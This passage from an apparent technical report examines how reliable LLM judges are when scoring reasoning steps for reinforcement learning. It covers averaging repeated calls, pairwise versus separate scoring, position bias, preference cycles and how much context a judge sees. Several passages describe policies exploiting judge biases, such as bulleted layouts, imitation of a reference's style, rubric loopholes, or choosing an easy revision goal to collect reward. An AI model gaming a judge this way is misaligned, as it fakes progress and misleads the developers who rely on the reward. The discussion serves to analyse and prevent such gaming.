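A constant shift in a judge's scores does no harm in GRPO either, as long as that judge scores the whole group, because subtracting the group's mean removes the shift. But the judges' severity often varied with essay quality. They marked strong essays down more than weak ones on two of the four English essay sets, did the reverse on a third, and showed no such pattern on the fourth. So neither a single correction per judge nor subtracting the group's mean can always fix the scores.

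Sunkavalli also looked for halo, the tendency for a judge's score on one criterion to influence its scores on the others. Because good writers tend to do well on all five ENEM criteria, the study measured halo as the correlation that remained between a judge's scores after a statistical model accounted for essay quality, judge severity and criterion difficulty. This correlation averaged 0.264 for the judges and 0.148 for trained human raters, a difference that just passed the planned test for whether the judges showed more halo than the human raters.

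However, the human figure came from different essays, in a different language and with different criteria. Sunkavalli then had the judges score two sets of English essays on the same traits as the human raters. The median judge's halo was 0.19 on the first set, where the human raters had 0.36 and 0.47, and 0.37 on the second, where they had 0.53 and 0.59. This reversed the earlier result, and Sunkavalli now regards the question as open.

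Halo could affect step scoring whether or not people are more prone to it. With the GPT-5.6 prompt described earlier, the judge rates a step's validity and its progress in one response, so a low rating for one could pull down the other. In the audit, scoring each criterion in a separate call cut the median halo of six inexpensive judges from 0.31 to 0.16.

The last part of the audit compared older and newer models in five pairs, four of them successive versions in the same family. The average ENEM score changed by between 19 and 133 points in every pair, with some newer models harsher and others more lenient. Agreement with the human scores also changed in four of the five pairs, although Sunkavalli had predicted that it would stay the same, which would have made the score changes hard to notice. During the study, the provider of one judge withdrew access to it, so it has no English scores.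 A judge that is highly repeatable this week may therefore be unavailable, or may score differently, when someone tries to reproduce a training run.

### Averaging repeated calls

Averaging several scores of the same step reduces random error. If each call adds independent error with variance σ²_repeat, the average of k calls has an error variance of σ²_repeat / k. Putting this into the ICC gives the Spearman–Brown formula,

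r_k = k·r_1 / (1 + (k − 1)·r_1),

where r_1 is the reliability of one call and r_k that of the average. If r_1 is 0.5, then averaging four calls gives 4 × 0.5 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.8, and eight calls give 0.89. The first few calls help most. In the essay audit, the variance between essays on the same topic was 13,716 and the variance between repeated calls was 1,877, so one call had a reliability of 0.88. Averaging three would raise it to 0.96.

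The formula assumes that the errors are independent. Averaging does not reduce an error that every call makes. Suppose the judge of the paper order adds two points to any draft with a bulleted list, and its scores also vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point. Averaging 16 calls cuts that standard deviation to a quarter of a point, but a bulleted draft still scores two points too high on average. Because the scores are less noisy, the policy can more easily learn that bulleted lists raise them.

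The essay audit shows how large this remaining error can be. It divides the variance of the ENEM scores into four main parts:

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays and between topics | 60.2% |
| General severity of the judge | 16.7% |
| Judge's particular view of an essay or topic | 15.3% |
| Repeated calls | 7.8% |

Averaging repeated calls to one judge reduces only the value in the last row. A single score typically differs from the average of the twelve judges by about 98 points for reasons other than the essay itself. Averaging unlimited calls to the same judge would reduce this difference only to about 88 points. The twelve judges may also share errors, which this calculation can't measure. Sunkavalli also tested whether any judge could match one trained rater's scores more closely than a second trained rater did. The best judge did so on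 only one of the four English essay sets.

Averaging would help the step-level judge in the first table even less. That judge almost always linked a given criterion to the same step across repeated calls, so averaging ten calls would hardly change the links on which it disagreed with people.

For pass-or-fail verdicts, the equivalent of averaging is a majority vote, which helps on steps the judge usually gets right and hurts on steps it usually gets wrong. If a judge gets a step right 70% of the time, the majority of three independent calls is right 78% of the time. If it gets a harder step right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time. On the summary task in *Rating Roulette*, a majority of three runs was 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points more accurate than the average single run, so cases the judge usually gets right were evidently more common.

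### Measured gains on RewardBench 2

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) reports much larger gains from averaging repeated scores. The test used 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, each with four responses. The judge scored each response separately from 1 to 10, and a question counted as correct only if the best response scored higher than the other three. GPT-5.4 got 71.7% of questions right with one call per response at temperature 1.0, and 81.5% with the average of eight calls.

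Two smaller versions of the model gained more, 14.4 and 19.1 percentage points. Three calls produced most of the improvement in all three models. Eight calls to the full-size model cost only about five times as much as one, because the provider charged for the prompt once.

Ties explain much of this improvement. With whole-number scores, two responses often tied for the highest score, and the test counts every tie as a failure. Averaging gives finer scores, such as 7.875 against 7.75, and ties fell from 20.4% of questions to 4.5%. In the other failures, a wrong response scored highest, and by subtraction their share rose from 7.9% to 14.0% of questions. Averaging therefore resolved many ties correctly but some incorrectly.

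Assuming the clear verdicts didn't change, averaging sent about 62% of the broken ties to the right response, whereas a coin toss would have sent half at best. The extra calls therefore added information about quality. But the same gain shouldn't be expected from a judge that gives each step a pass or a fail, or from a test in which ties are rare.

### Small differences between steps

A judge is least repeatable when comparing similar pieces of work, and rewards usually depend on the differences between such pieces. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested judges on an easy set of answers from six models of very different ability and a hard set from a single model, as in reinforcement learning. The judges gave contradictory verdicts about three times as often on the hard set, where even the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, did so in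 nearly a quarter of cases. The test swaps the order of the two answers between calls, so these figures combine random variation with the effect of order.

Overall scores can hide changes in a judge's verdicts from one run to the next. When Feng and colleagues ran the whole test ten times with two smaller judges, the average rate of contradiction barely changed, because errors on individual pairs cancel out over 650 questions. The average is therefore good for comparing judges, but a policy in training receives the individual verdicts, which are less stable.

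Rewarding the gain from one draft to the next makes the problem worse, because the gain is the difference between two scores and both contain error. Suppose the quality of drafts has a variance of 4 and each score has an error variance of 1. A single score then has a reliability of 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. Successive drafts are usually alike, so suppose the true gains have a variance of only 1. The error variance of a gain is 1 + 1 = 2, so its reliability is 1 / (1 + 2), or about 0.33. The judge would have to score each draft eight times, with the scores averaged, to raise the reliability of the gain to 0.8.

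In a longer series, each score between the first and last also affects two rewards. If a judge scores the second of three drafts a point too high, the reward for the first revision is a point too high and the reward for the second is a point too low. The total for the series is still right, but the policy gets credit for the wrong revision.

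## Is comparing outputs steadier than scoring each alone?

A judge that scores two drafts in separate calls may apply a slightly different standard each time. If it scores both in one call, any extra harshness lowers both scores and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Comparing the drafts in one call could therefore recover some of the reliability lost when the gain between them is calculated from separate scores.

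### Error in a difference

Let σ² be the error variance of each score and ρ the correlation between the errors in the two scores. The error variance of the gain is then

2σ²(1 − ρ).

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the gain has twice the error variance of a single score. If the errors are always equal, ρ is 1 and they cancel out.

Suppose the policy has already corrected step 3 of the paper order and now makes a smaller change by rewriting step 4 as "$188 is $12 below $200, so the budget is enough." As an illustration, let the true gain be 0.5 on a 10-point scale, and let each score have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.8. With separate calls and independent errors, the standard deviation of the gain's error is 0.8 × √2 ≈ 1.13, so the judge scores the revision higher about 67% of the time. If scoring both drafts in one call raises ρ, the correlation between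 their errors, to 0.75, the standard deviation halves to 0.57 and the judge scores the revision higher about 81% of the time. Separate scoring would have to average four calls per draft to match that.

Classical test theory, which psychologists developed for exam scores, has a standard formula for this problem. If the two sets of scores have equal variance and independent errors, the reliability of the difference is

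r_D = (r − r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂),

where r is the average reliability of the two scores and r₁₂ is the correlation between them. In the earlier example of successive drafts, each score had a reliability of 0.8 and the two scores would correlate at 0.7, so the formula gives 0.1 / 0.3, or the same 0.33 as before. The more alike two drafts are, the closer r₁₂ gets to r and the less reliable the gain becomes. A shared call helps by breaking the formula's assumption of independent errors. With ρ at 0.75, the reliability in the same example rises from 0.33 to 0.67.

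A constant shift in a judge's scores cancels when one score is subtracted from another, even if the outputs were scored in separate calls. Judging both outputs in one call therefore helps only with the part of the judge's standard that changes between calls. None of the studies below measured ρ directly, so the evidence for a benefit comes from how often each format orders the outputs correctly and how much its verdicts vary.

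### Ties in separate scores

The calculation also assumes that a judge can return any number. Most judges return whole numbers, and in the example above, rounding would give the two drafts the same score about 30% of the time. The policy would then get no reward for the improvement.

Ties can be much more common than that. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. Three of the four answers came from one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and the fourth from a larger Llama model, so many were close in quality. The judge could give any score from 0 to 100 but gave only about 20 different scores, and 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt tied. The dataset's reference scores tied on 16% of pairs.

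The judge's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all prompts and answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. The correlations differ because most of the variance is between prompts (74% for the judge's scores and 81% for the reference scores). The judge's scores were fairly good at indicating which prompts tend to get good answers, but a policy trained with GRPO can't learn from this because GRPO removes it by subtracting each prompt's mean score.

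Landesberg then used the judge's scores to pick the best of the four answers, breaking ties at random. This achieved 21.0% of the possible gain over picking at random, where 100% means always picking the answer with the highest reference score.

To test whether comparison would do better than separate scoring, Landesberg gave the same judge 7,000 pairs of answers and asked which answer in each pair was better, allowing ties. The table compares these verdicts with the ones implied by the separate scores for the same pairs.

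| Format | Ties | Correct on untied pairs | Correct, counting a tie as half | Possible gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 75.2% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
| Pairwise comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from having fewer ties. If the pairwise verdicts had been right only 75.2% of the time when they weren't ties, the fourth column would still have risen to about 74%. On the 3,662 pairs where the separate scores tied but the reference scores differed, the judge chose an answer 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of those choices, so it could often distinguish answers it had scored the same. Its accuracy ranged from 66.3% on pairs with a small difference in reference scores to 94.1% on pairs with a large one.

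The recovery figures are probably higher than they would be for close pairs alone, because 500 of the 7,000 pairs set an ordinary answer against a deliberately bad one. Those pairs raise the results of both formats, so the difference between the formats is more informative than either figure alone.

Averaging repeated scores can also break ties. On 500 of the prompts, averaging five scores per answer cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Lail and Markham's gain from averaging was much larger, so the value of breaking ties this way evidently depends on the judge and the material.

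These were whole chatbot answers, but two smaller tests in the same paper are closer to training on reasoning. On 512 mathematics problems with known answers, the correlation within a problem was 0.30 and 37% of pairs tied. On 24 prompts where one model wrote all four answers, as in GRPO, the judge recovered 2.2% of the possible gain. That figure is rough because there were so few prompts, but it shows that scoring answers separately may do little to distinguish them when they are alike.

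### Comparing parts of a trajectory

Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, compared the formats on parts of trajectories, which are closer to steps. The task was LunarLander, a simulation in which a policy steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Yu took 279 points in time from five stages of training and wrote 2,046 text descriptions of what different trajectories did from those points on. Two judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored each description from 0 to 10, compared descriptions two at a time, and ranked all those from the same point. Yu fixed the analysis before collecting the data and used the simulation's reward to determine the correct order.

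| Judge | Separate scores | Groupwise ranking | Pairwise comparison | Ties in separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 50% |

Both kinds of comparison were 7 to 10 percentage points more accurate than separate scoring, counting a tie as half correct. The stronger judge was slightly better than the weaker one at ranking but slightly worse at scoring, because it gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0.

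By subtraction, the untied scores were right about 63% of the time for Flash-Lite and 61% for Flash. If each judge had been equally accurate on the pairs it tied, breaking the ties would account for most of the ranking's advantage with Flash-Lite and about half with Flash, and more accurate verdicts would account for the rest.

Comparison didn't help when two outcomes were nearly equal, and every format was close to chance. This fits the earlier arithmetic. If the true gain were 0.1 instead of 0.5, separate scoring would get the direction right about 54% of the time and shared scoring about 57%. A shared call is most useful for moderate improvements, where the difference is large enough to detect but ordinary error can still hide it.

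The low accuracy was partly due to a mismatch between the criterion in the judges' prompt and the one used to check their verdicts. Both judges ranked a crash below a safe outcome every time, but they agreed with the simulation's reward on only 62–66% of pairs comparing a landing with a run that timed out. In 76% of those timed-out runs, the craft was already standing still on both legs and missed the landing bonus only because its engines were still firing slightly. The judges' instructions didn't mention engines. Switching from scores to comparisons can't fix this kind of mismatch.

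The items described physical events instead of reasoning, and they were longer than single steps because they covered everything that happened after a given point. The result applies to steps better than a result about whole chatbot answers does, but it needs to be repeated on reasoning with stronger judges.

### Choosing between next steps

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, applied pairwise comparison to single steps of mathematical reasoning. Their model writes six candidates for the next step, then judges them in pairs, given the problem and the steps so far. A candidate's score is the number of comparisons it wins. The best candidate is added to the solution, and the best and worst become a training example for direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred text more likely and the rejected text less likely.

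For the paper order, the candidates for step 3 might include "14 × 12 = 158" and "14 × 12 = 168". Both follow the same steps 1 and 2, so the judge only has to compare the products. A judge comparing two finished solutions would also have to weigh every other difference between them.

In a test with GPT-4o as the judge, Zhang and colleagues report a consistency of 0.84 for comparing steps and 0.72 for scoring whole solutions. Agreement with people was 0.88 for comparing steps and 0.32 for scoring solutions. These results favor comparing steps, but they don't isolate the effect of comparison, because the judge also had much less to assess when comparing steps. Chance agreement also differs between the two methods, since a judge that picks one of two steps at random agrees with a person half the time, while a random score on a longer scale matches much less often. A fairer test would have the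 judge score the same steps one at a time.

Training on written verdicts raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on 500 pairs of steps to 92.8%, from 57.2% with three examples in the prompt. The test pairs were probably easier than average, because Zhang and colleagues had kept a pair only if OpenAI's o1 gave the same verdict whichever step came first and agreed with a process reward model. This filter removes many of the close calls.

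Training the 7-billion-parameter model for three rounds on its own step comparisons raised its average on six mathematics benchmarks from 51.3% to 55.7%. A version that scored whole solutions rose from 51.9% to 53.1%. The 72-billion-parameter model improved from 55.9% to 60.6% with step comparisons, though most of that gain came from two small competition sets, and fell from 57.1% to 55.8% with whole-solution scores. As in the GPT-4o test, the format and the amount of text changed together, so the results can't be attributed to comparison alone.

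### Ranking a group in one call

A groupwise ranking extends the shared standard to every attempt at a problem. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, used one for questions about images. A program first checks the final answers, and then gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, ranks the reasoning of the attempts that passed. It sorts them into tiers and may put several in the same tier. If K attempts passed, an attempt with b others ranked below it and c tied with it gets

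s = (b + c/2) / (K − 1).

The auxiliary reward is s minus the average s of the passing attempts. If the judge ranks A first, B and C tied, and D last, then A gets +0.5, B and C get 0, and D gets −0.5. D still earns the reward for a correct answer, but its total is lower than the others'.

Jia and colleagues measured stability by assigning rewards four times, at temperature 0.7, to eight attempts at each of 500 questions. The average variance of an attempt's reward was 0.026 when the judge scored each attempt separately and 37.6% lower, at 0.016, when it ranked them.

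That fall in variance may not come from steadier judgments. Wrong attempts always get a ranking reward of 0, as does a correct attempt with no correct rival, so these rewards can't vary between runs. If half of the attempts had such fixed rewards and the average included them, the variance of the remaining rewards would be about 0.032, higher than with separate scores. Variance between runs also needs to be compared with the spread between attempts. A ranking spreads attempts across a fixed range, while separate scores may bunch near the top, so a ranking could distinguish attempts more reliably even if its rewards varied more between runs. An intraclass correlation accounts for both and would show which method is more reliable.

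Ranking improved the training results modestly. On five benchmarks, the policy trained with rankings gave a correct answer supported by its reasoning 54.7% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the policy trained with separate scores. Other rules for turning ranks into rewards gave results as low as 53.2%.

Rankings also omit how far apart the attempts are in quality. The best attempt in a group gets the same reward whether it is far better than the next one or barely better, and that reward is positive even if the reasoning in all of them is poor. Separate scores can in principle show that every attempt in a group is weak, though GRPO would discard this information.

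### Comparing with a fixed reference

A judge can compare each candidate with the same reference instead of with the other candidates. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, tried this on replies to people seeking advice on Reddit. They wanted replies that took the same approach as a human reply, for example by being equally comforting or challenging. In one version, a judge scored the candidate and the human reply separately and a program calculated the difference. In the other, the judge saw both replies and estimated the difference directly.

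Two judge models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B, agreed more when they estimated the difference between two candidates directly than when they scored each separately. In a test on 300 situations with six candidates each, their preferences within a situation correlated at 0.71 with direct estimates and 0.36 with separate scores. They agreed on which of two candidates was closer to the reference in 88% of pairs with direct estimates, compared with 75% with separate scores.

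If random error were the only cause of disagreement, each judge would have to average four to five separate scores to raise the correlation from 0.36 to 0.71, according to the Spearman–Brown formula. Averaging couldn't close the gap if the judges also interpreted the scale differently. Seeing a reference may help with both problems, because "more comforting than this reply" is easier to interpret than a point on an abstract scale. However, the direct estimates were averaged over both orders of presentation, which may explain part of their advantage. Agreement between two judges also doesn't show that either is right.

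The advantage didn't clearly extend to overall quality. Kumar and colleagues selected training replies by quality, using either comparative or separate scores, with a single training run for each method. One judge's ratings of the trained models for truth and accountability rose by 0.31 points on a seven-point scale with comparative selection and 0.32 with separate selection. The other judge's ratings rose by 0.24 and 0.26. The test didn't measure how repeatable the selection scores were, so comparison may still have been steadier without affecting the result.

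ExpRL scores successive prefixes of a solution separately, then subtracts one score from the other. A judge could instead see both prefixes alongside the reference solution and estimate the gain directly. The advice study suggests this might be more reliable, though nobody has tested it on ExpRL's prefixes.

### Position bias

When a judge compares items, their order can affect the verdict, an error that separate scoring doesn't have. In Yu's test, rankings from two different orders had a consistency of 0.74 for Flash-Lite and 0.87 for Flash, so the stronger judge reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

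The usual remedy is to ask in both orders. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, average the judge's probabilities:

p′(A beats B) = ½ [p(A beats B, A first) + 1 − p(B beats A, B first)].

Suppose a judge sees the revised paper order first and gives it an 80% chance of being better. When the original comes first, the judge gives the original a 60% chance, leaving 40% for the revision. The revision's average is 60%, a mild preference for it. A judge that returned only a winner would choose whichever draft came first, and the developer would have to count the result as a tie. Asking in both orders doubles the number of calls and brings back some of the ties that comparison was supposed to remove.

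Order matters especially when scoring revisions, because it is natural to show the old draft before the new one. A judge that favors the second position would then reward every revision, including one that changes nothing. Randomizing the order turns this constant advantage into noise. Yu shows that this noise leaves the average training update unchanged as long as the order doesn't depend on the policy's actions.

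### Preference cycles

Pairwise verdicts can also contradict one another even when the order in which the drafts are presented has no effect. A judge might prefer draft A to B because its arithmetic is right, B to C because it is clearer, and C to A because it is more complete. These verdicts form a cycle, so no ranking of the three drafts fits all of them. Separate scores and single rankings of the whole group can't form cycles, because each puts the drafts in a consistent order.

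Qian and colleagues measure the cycle rate, which is the number of three-way cycles divided by the number of possible sets of three items. A judge that picked winners at random would average 0.25. Eight open models with at most 9 billion parameters averaged 0.44 when judging how engaging dialogue replies were. With six replies per dialogue and one verdict per pair, the highest possible rate is 0.40, so the 0.44 probably includes contradictions caused by the order in which replies were shown, as well as true cycles. These models were also small and judged a vague quality, so the rate could be much lower for strong judges assessing whether steps are valid.

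If three candidate steps form a cycle, each wins once and their scores are equal, so there is no best or worst step to train the policy on. When all the candidates have the same number of wins, Zhang and colleagues discard the previous step and generate again. Qian and colleagues instead fit a single ranking to the verdicts of several judges and give less weight to judges whose verdicts fit it poorly. On summaries, these weights correlated at 0.72 with each judge's agreement with people, although the method used no human labels. The method can't correct a bias that most of the judges share.

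### Preferences for surface features

Scoring two items in one call cancels only the errors that affect both equally. If a judge gives bulleted lists higher scores and only one draft has them, the error remains in the difference between the scores. In the illustrative example, suppose the half-point gain comes from the bullets and the reasoning is no better. Separate scoring would favor the bulleted draft 67% of the time, and shared scoring 81%. As with averaging, less noise makes the bias easier for the policy to learn.

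Ties can also hide a small bias. A judge that scores two equally well-reasoned drafts separately may give both an 8, even if one has a slightly more attractive layout. If the judge has to choose between them, it may pick the one with the better layout. Landesberg notes that Jeong and colleagues found in 2025 that comparison can amplify a judge's biases. Allowing ties should reduce this risk, but the judge in Landesberg's test declared a tie on only 3.9% of pairs.

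### Cost and best-of-four tests

Comparing every pair among n items takes n(n − 1)/2 calls, or twice as many if each pair is judged in both orders. A group of eight attempts needs 28 or 56 calls, compared with eight for separate scores or one for a groupwise ranking. The number of calls grows further when the judge compares individual steps. Six candidates per step make 15 pairs, and the 72-billion-parameter model in the self-rewarding study initially averaged 8.4 steps per solution on MATH, a set of competition problems. Judging each pair once would take about 126 calls per solution.

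The extra calls don't always help. Landesberg ran a stricter test in which the judge had to pick the best of four answers, either from four separate scores or from comparisons of all six pairs. A third version compared only four of the six pairs, so it used about as many tokens as separate scoring. The table shows the share of the possible gain that each version recovered.

| Judge | Prompts | Separate scores | All six pairs | Four pairs |
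|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

Separate scoring did better with both judges, and comparing all the pairs used more than twice as many tokens. The samples are small, though, and comparing four pairs did better than comparing all six, which suggests some of the differences are noise. GPT-5's separate scores recovered 79.8% here but only 21.0% in the main study, so the two tests must differ in more than size. Together, the tests show that a large gain on isolated pairs doesn't guarantee a better choice among several candidates.

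The choice of judge can matter as much as whether it compares outputs or scores each one alone. On the same 500 prompts, scoring outputs separately with GPT-5.2 recovered 69.4% of the possible gain, while doing so with Llama 3.3 70B recovered 18.6%. A developer with a fixed budget may gain more by paying for a stronger judge than for more comparisons with a weak one.

Comparing fewer items also reduces the judging work. In Yu's simulations, comparing all trajectories at every tenth time step used about 10% of the possible comparisons and kept at least 99% of the policy's final performance on two tasks. A variant that also learned a baseline from the comparisons lost 23% on one of those tasks. The simulations based these comparisons on the true reward, so the reduction could be smaller with a language-model judge that makes mistakes.

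A scorer can also be trained on comparisons and then score each item alone. Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this for generated images in *Think Before You Score*. They first used a Bradley–Terry reward, which kept increasing as the gap between the preferred and rejected images' scores widened, even when the order was already right. This pushed scores towards the two ends of the scale, where fine differences disappear. They replaced it with a reward that stops increasing once an image's score differs from the other image's average score by a set margin in the right direction.

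## Should a judge see the whole work or only what changed?

The revised paper order changes steps 1 and 3 and leaves steps 2 and 4 as they were. If a judge compares the complete drafts, the new bullets in step 1 can affect its verdict on the correction in step 3. Showing the judge only step 3 prevents this, but then it can't check whether the correction has made another step wrong.

### Four amounts of context

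Suppose step 4 of the first draft had repeated the total from step 3: "$178 is $22 below $200, so the budget is enough." The policy corrects the total to $188 in step 3 but leaves step 4 unchanged, so the revision contains two different totals.

A judge that sees only the new step 3 can check that 14 × 12 is 168. It can't check the total, because the delivery charge is in step 1, and it can't see that step 4 now contradicts step 3. If it also sees the question and the earlier steps, it can check the total, but it still needs step 4 to find the contradiction. A judge that sees the full trajectory can find both problems, but it also sees the final answer. It might then excuse a false total because "the budget is enough" is right, which is the mistake that step scoring was supposed to prevent.

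Another option is a diff, the format programmers use to review changes. It marks the lines that an edit removed and added, usually with a few unchanged lines around them, so the judge doesn't have to search two drafts for a two-digit correction. Step 4 comes right after step 3, so a diff would probably include it, but a contradiction forty tool calls later would not appear.

| What the judge sees | Errors it can miss | Irrelevant material it lets in |
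|---|---|---|
| The step alone | Figures copied wrongly from earlier steps; conflicts with later steps | The step's own wording and layout |
| The step and everything before it | Conflicts with later steps | Layout and quality of the earlier steps |
| The full trajectory | Small errors that are easy to overlook in a long text | The final answer; overall length and style |
| Two versions with the differences marked | Old errors in unchanged text; conflicts outside the lines shown | Cosmetic changes; which version is newer |

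The right choice depends partly on what the score should reward. If an agent makes a sensible tool call and the server then crashes, seeing the later steps can mislead a judge about the quality of the call. When a policy revises a draft, however, it can see the whole draft and could have updated any of its steps.

A judge that sees earlier steps also needs a rule for handling mistakes in them. Xie and colleagues, whose step-linked rubrics gave nearly identical verdicts on repeated calls, used a separate judge to check single steps. They gave it the question, the known answer, the previous steps and the current step, and instructed it to assume that the previous steps were correct. Under this rule, "$178 is $22 below $200" passes because it follows from step 3.

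They applied this check to about 1,000 solutions from a small model. The judge marked 18.2% of steps as wrong in solutions with a right answer, and 49.9% as correct in solutions with a wrong answer. Both figures are reasons not to give every step in a solution the same reward. But the second figure would probably be lower under the error propagation rule described earlier, which counts a step as incorrect if it builds on an earlier mistake.

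### Removing parts of the input

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested how much reward models depend on each part of their input. They removed the question, the first half of the steps, the second half, or all the steps, which left only the final answer. They also tried pairing each solution with the wrong question or changing the numbers in the question. They measured |r − r*|, the absolute difference between the original reward and the reward for the altered input.

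Removing the question generally changed the reward least, and removing all the steps changed it most. Removing the second half of the steps often changed the reward more than removing the first half. The table shows how these removals affected the choice of a best solution, measured by average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems. The first reward model chose among 16 solutions from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, and the other two chose among eight from a much weaker model.

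| Input to the reward model | Skywork process model | Llama outcome model | Llama process model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and full solution | 66.5% | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| No question | 66.1% | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| First half of steps removed | 65.5% | 32.2% | 30.8% |
| Second half of steps removed | 64.6% | 32.6% | 29.7% |
| Wrong question | 65.4% | 24.0% | 23.2% |
| No reward model used | 64.4% | 24.8% | 24.8% |

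Without the question, the three reward models lost 19%, 29% and 23% of the improvement they had provided over using no reward model. This is a larger effect than Xu and colleagues suggest when they call it minor. For the outcome model, removing the question reduced the improvement about as much as removing half of the solution.

The paper concludes that reward models check whether a solution is coherent, not whether it answers the question, but the results have other possible explanations. Solutions often repeat the question, as step 1 of the paper order does, so removing the question may remove little information. A good judge should also produce the sharp fall seen with a wrong question, because every candidate is then a wrong answer and the judge has no basis for choosing among them. The Skywork result better supports the paper's conclusion, since that model's choices still beat the 64.4%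 baseline by one percentage point when the question was wrong.

The process models rate a trajectory by the score of its last step, so removing the second half of a solution also means that the rating comes from a step in the middle. All three models were also trained to output a number directly. A prompted judge that writes out its checks could depend on the question more or less than they do, so a developer would have to repeat the test on the judge they use.

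### Scores that depend on earlier steps

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, argue against scoring steps in isolation. Most process reward models, they write, classify each step separately, even though the correctness of a step depends on the ones before it. Their alternative, conditional reward modelling, starts from z, the first step after which the reasoning can no longer reach the right answer. The model estimates

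h(t) = Pr(z = t | z ≥ t),

the probability that the reasoning fails at step t, given that it hadn't failed earlier. The probability that it is still sound after step t is

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)),

and the reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)). The rewards for all T steps add up to log S(T), so each step's contribution to the predicted outcome is explicit.

Suppose the office has only $180, so the false total of $178 leads to a wrong answer. If the model estimates h as 0.02, 0.02, 0.90 and 0.05 for the four steps, step 3, which caused the problem, gets the largest penalty, log 0.10 ≈ −2.30. Step 4 is barely penalized, at log 0.95 ≈ −0.05, because its score reflects only the chance of a new failure. S(4), the estimated chance that the whole solution is right, is about 0.09.

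Here, scoring steps in isolation means giving them scores that have no defined relation to one another. A process reward model can score step 4 in isolation from step 3 even if it reads every earlier step.

The method is poorly suited to scoring revisions for two reasons. Because 1 − h(t) is never above 1, no reward is positive, so a step that corrects an earlier mistake can score at most zero. The final answer also determines the training labels. With the original $200 budget, the answer is right despite the false product, so all four steps would be labeled sound.

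Zhang and colleagues compared their reward model with others they retrained on the same data. In one test, the reward model's scores were used repeatedly to select which partial solutions a policy should extend. With 100 candidates, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy solved 63.0% of MATH500 with conditional rewards and 58.0% with an ordinary process reward model. With Llama 3.1 8B as the policy, the lead was smaller, 41.0% against 39.5%, and a third method did slightly better than both. The comparison supports linking the scores, but it doesn't test how much of the trajectory a judge should read.

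### When a reference solution is in the prompt

A judge can also be given context from outside the policy's work, such as a reference answer. In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested six judges with and without a reference answer in the prompt. On ordinary pairs of responses, the reference made every judge more accurate at identifying the better one. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 69.2% to 74.0%.

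They then had a model rewrite the weaker responses to exploit the reference, while trying to preserve their meaning. On these pairs, adding the reference, which usually helps a judge, made all six judges less accurate. Most of the losses were small, but DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 64.3% to 59.8%.

In a test close to step scoring, they rewrote wrong solutions to olympiad problems from ProcessBench in the style of the official solution. GPT-4o-mini then missed 55% of the first errors it had located before, compared with 8% without the rewriting. DeepSeek-V3 missed 31%, compared with 15%. ExpRL's judge also works from a reference solution. The policy never sees this solution, which makes deliberate imitation harder, but training could still favor whatever style the references share.

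### Restricting the criteria to an edit

A developer can also narrow the criteria without hiding any text. The developer states what the edit was meant to change, has the judge score only the criteria that follow from that purpose, and runs a separate check for damage elsewhere.

For the paper order, the purpose might be to correct the product in step 3 and every figure that depends on it. The criteria could then be:

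- The product of 14 and 12 is correct.
- The total includes the delivery charge.
- Later steps use the new total.

The revision with the outdated figure in step 4 meets two of the three criteria. The bulleted layout of step 1 affects none of them, so it should receive no credit.

For the damage check, the judge needs to see both complete drafts and identify statements that were right before and are wrong now. If the policy deleted the delivery charge from step 1 while adding the bullets, the damage check should catch it. The list above might not, since step 3 could still include the $20. The reward can then be the gain on the named criteria minus a penalty for each new fault. Faults already in the first draft shouldn't count, because the edit didn't cause them.

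The damage check matters because judges tend to overlook features that a narrow rubric leaves out, which Li and colleagues call criteria loophole bias. They edited creative writing to exploit such gaps and counted how often the score rose by at least half a point. With Qwen2.5-32B as the judge, it did so for 27% of edited texts and 15% of unedited ones. In role-play dialogues, where the rubric deducted points for specific faults, the general-purpose judges showed almost no effect. However, the score from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, rose by at least half a point for 30% of the edited dialogues and 15% of the unedited ones.

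If the policy chooses the purpose of its own revision, it can pick an easy one, such as "put step 1 into a list", and earn reward by meeting every criterion without correcting the arithmetic. It is safer to take the purpose from the task or from the feedback that prompted the revision.

This approach suits software because programmers already record changes as diffs. The evaluation prompts for Zed, a code editor, show the judge a diff, and a later version replaced an abstract score with a count of the criteria met. In the paper order, "two of three criteria met" points to the outdated figure in step 4, while "7 out of 10" doesn't identify the problem. However, a simple count gives every criterion the same weight, so an untidy comment can lower the score as much as a broken function.

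### Linking rubric items to steps

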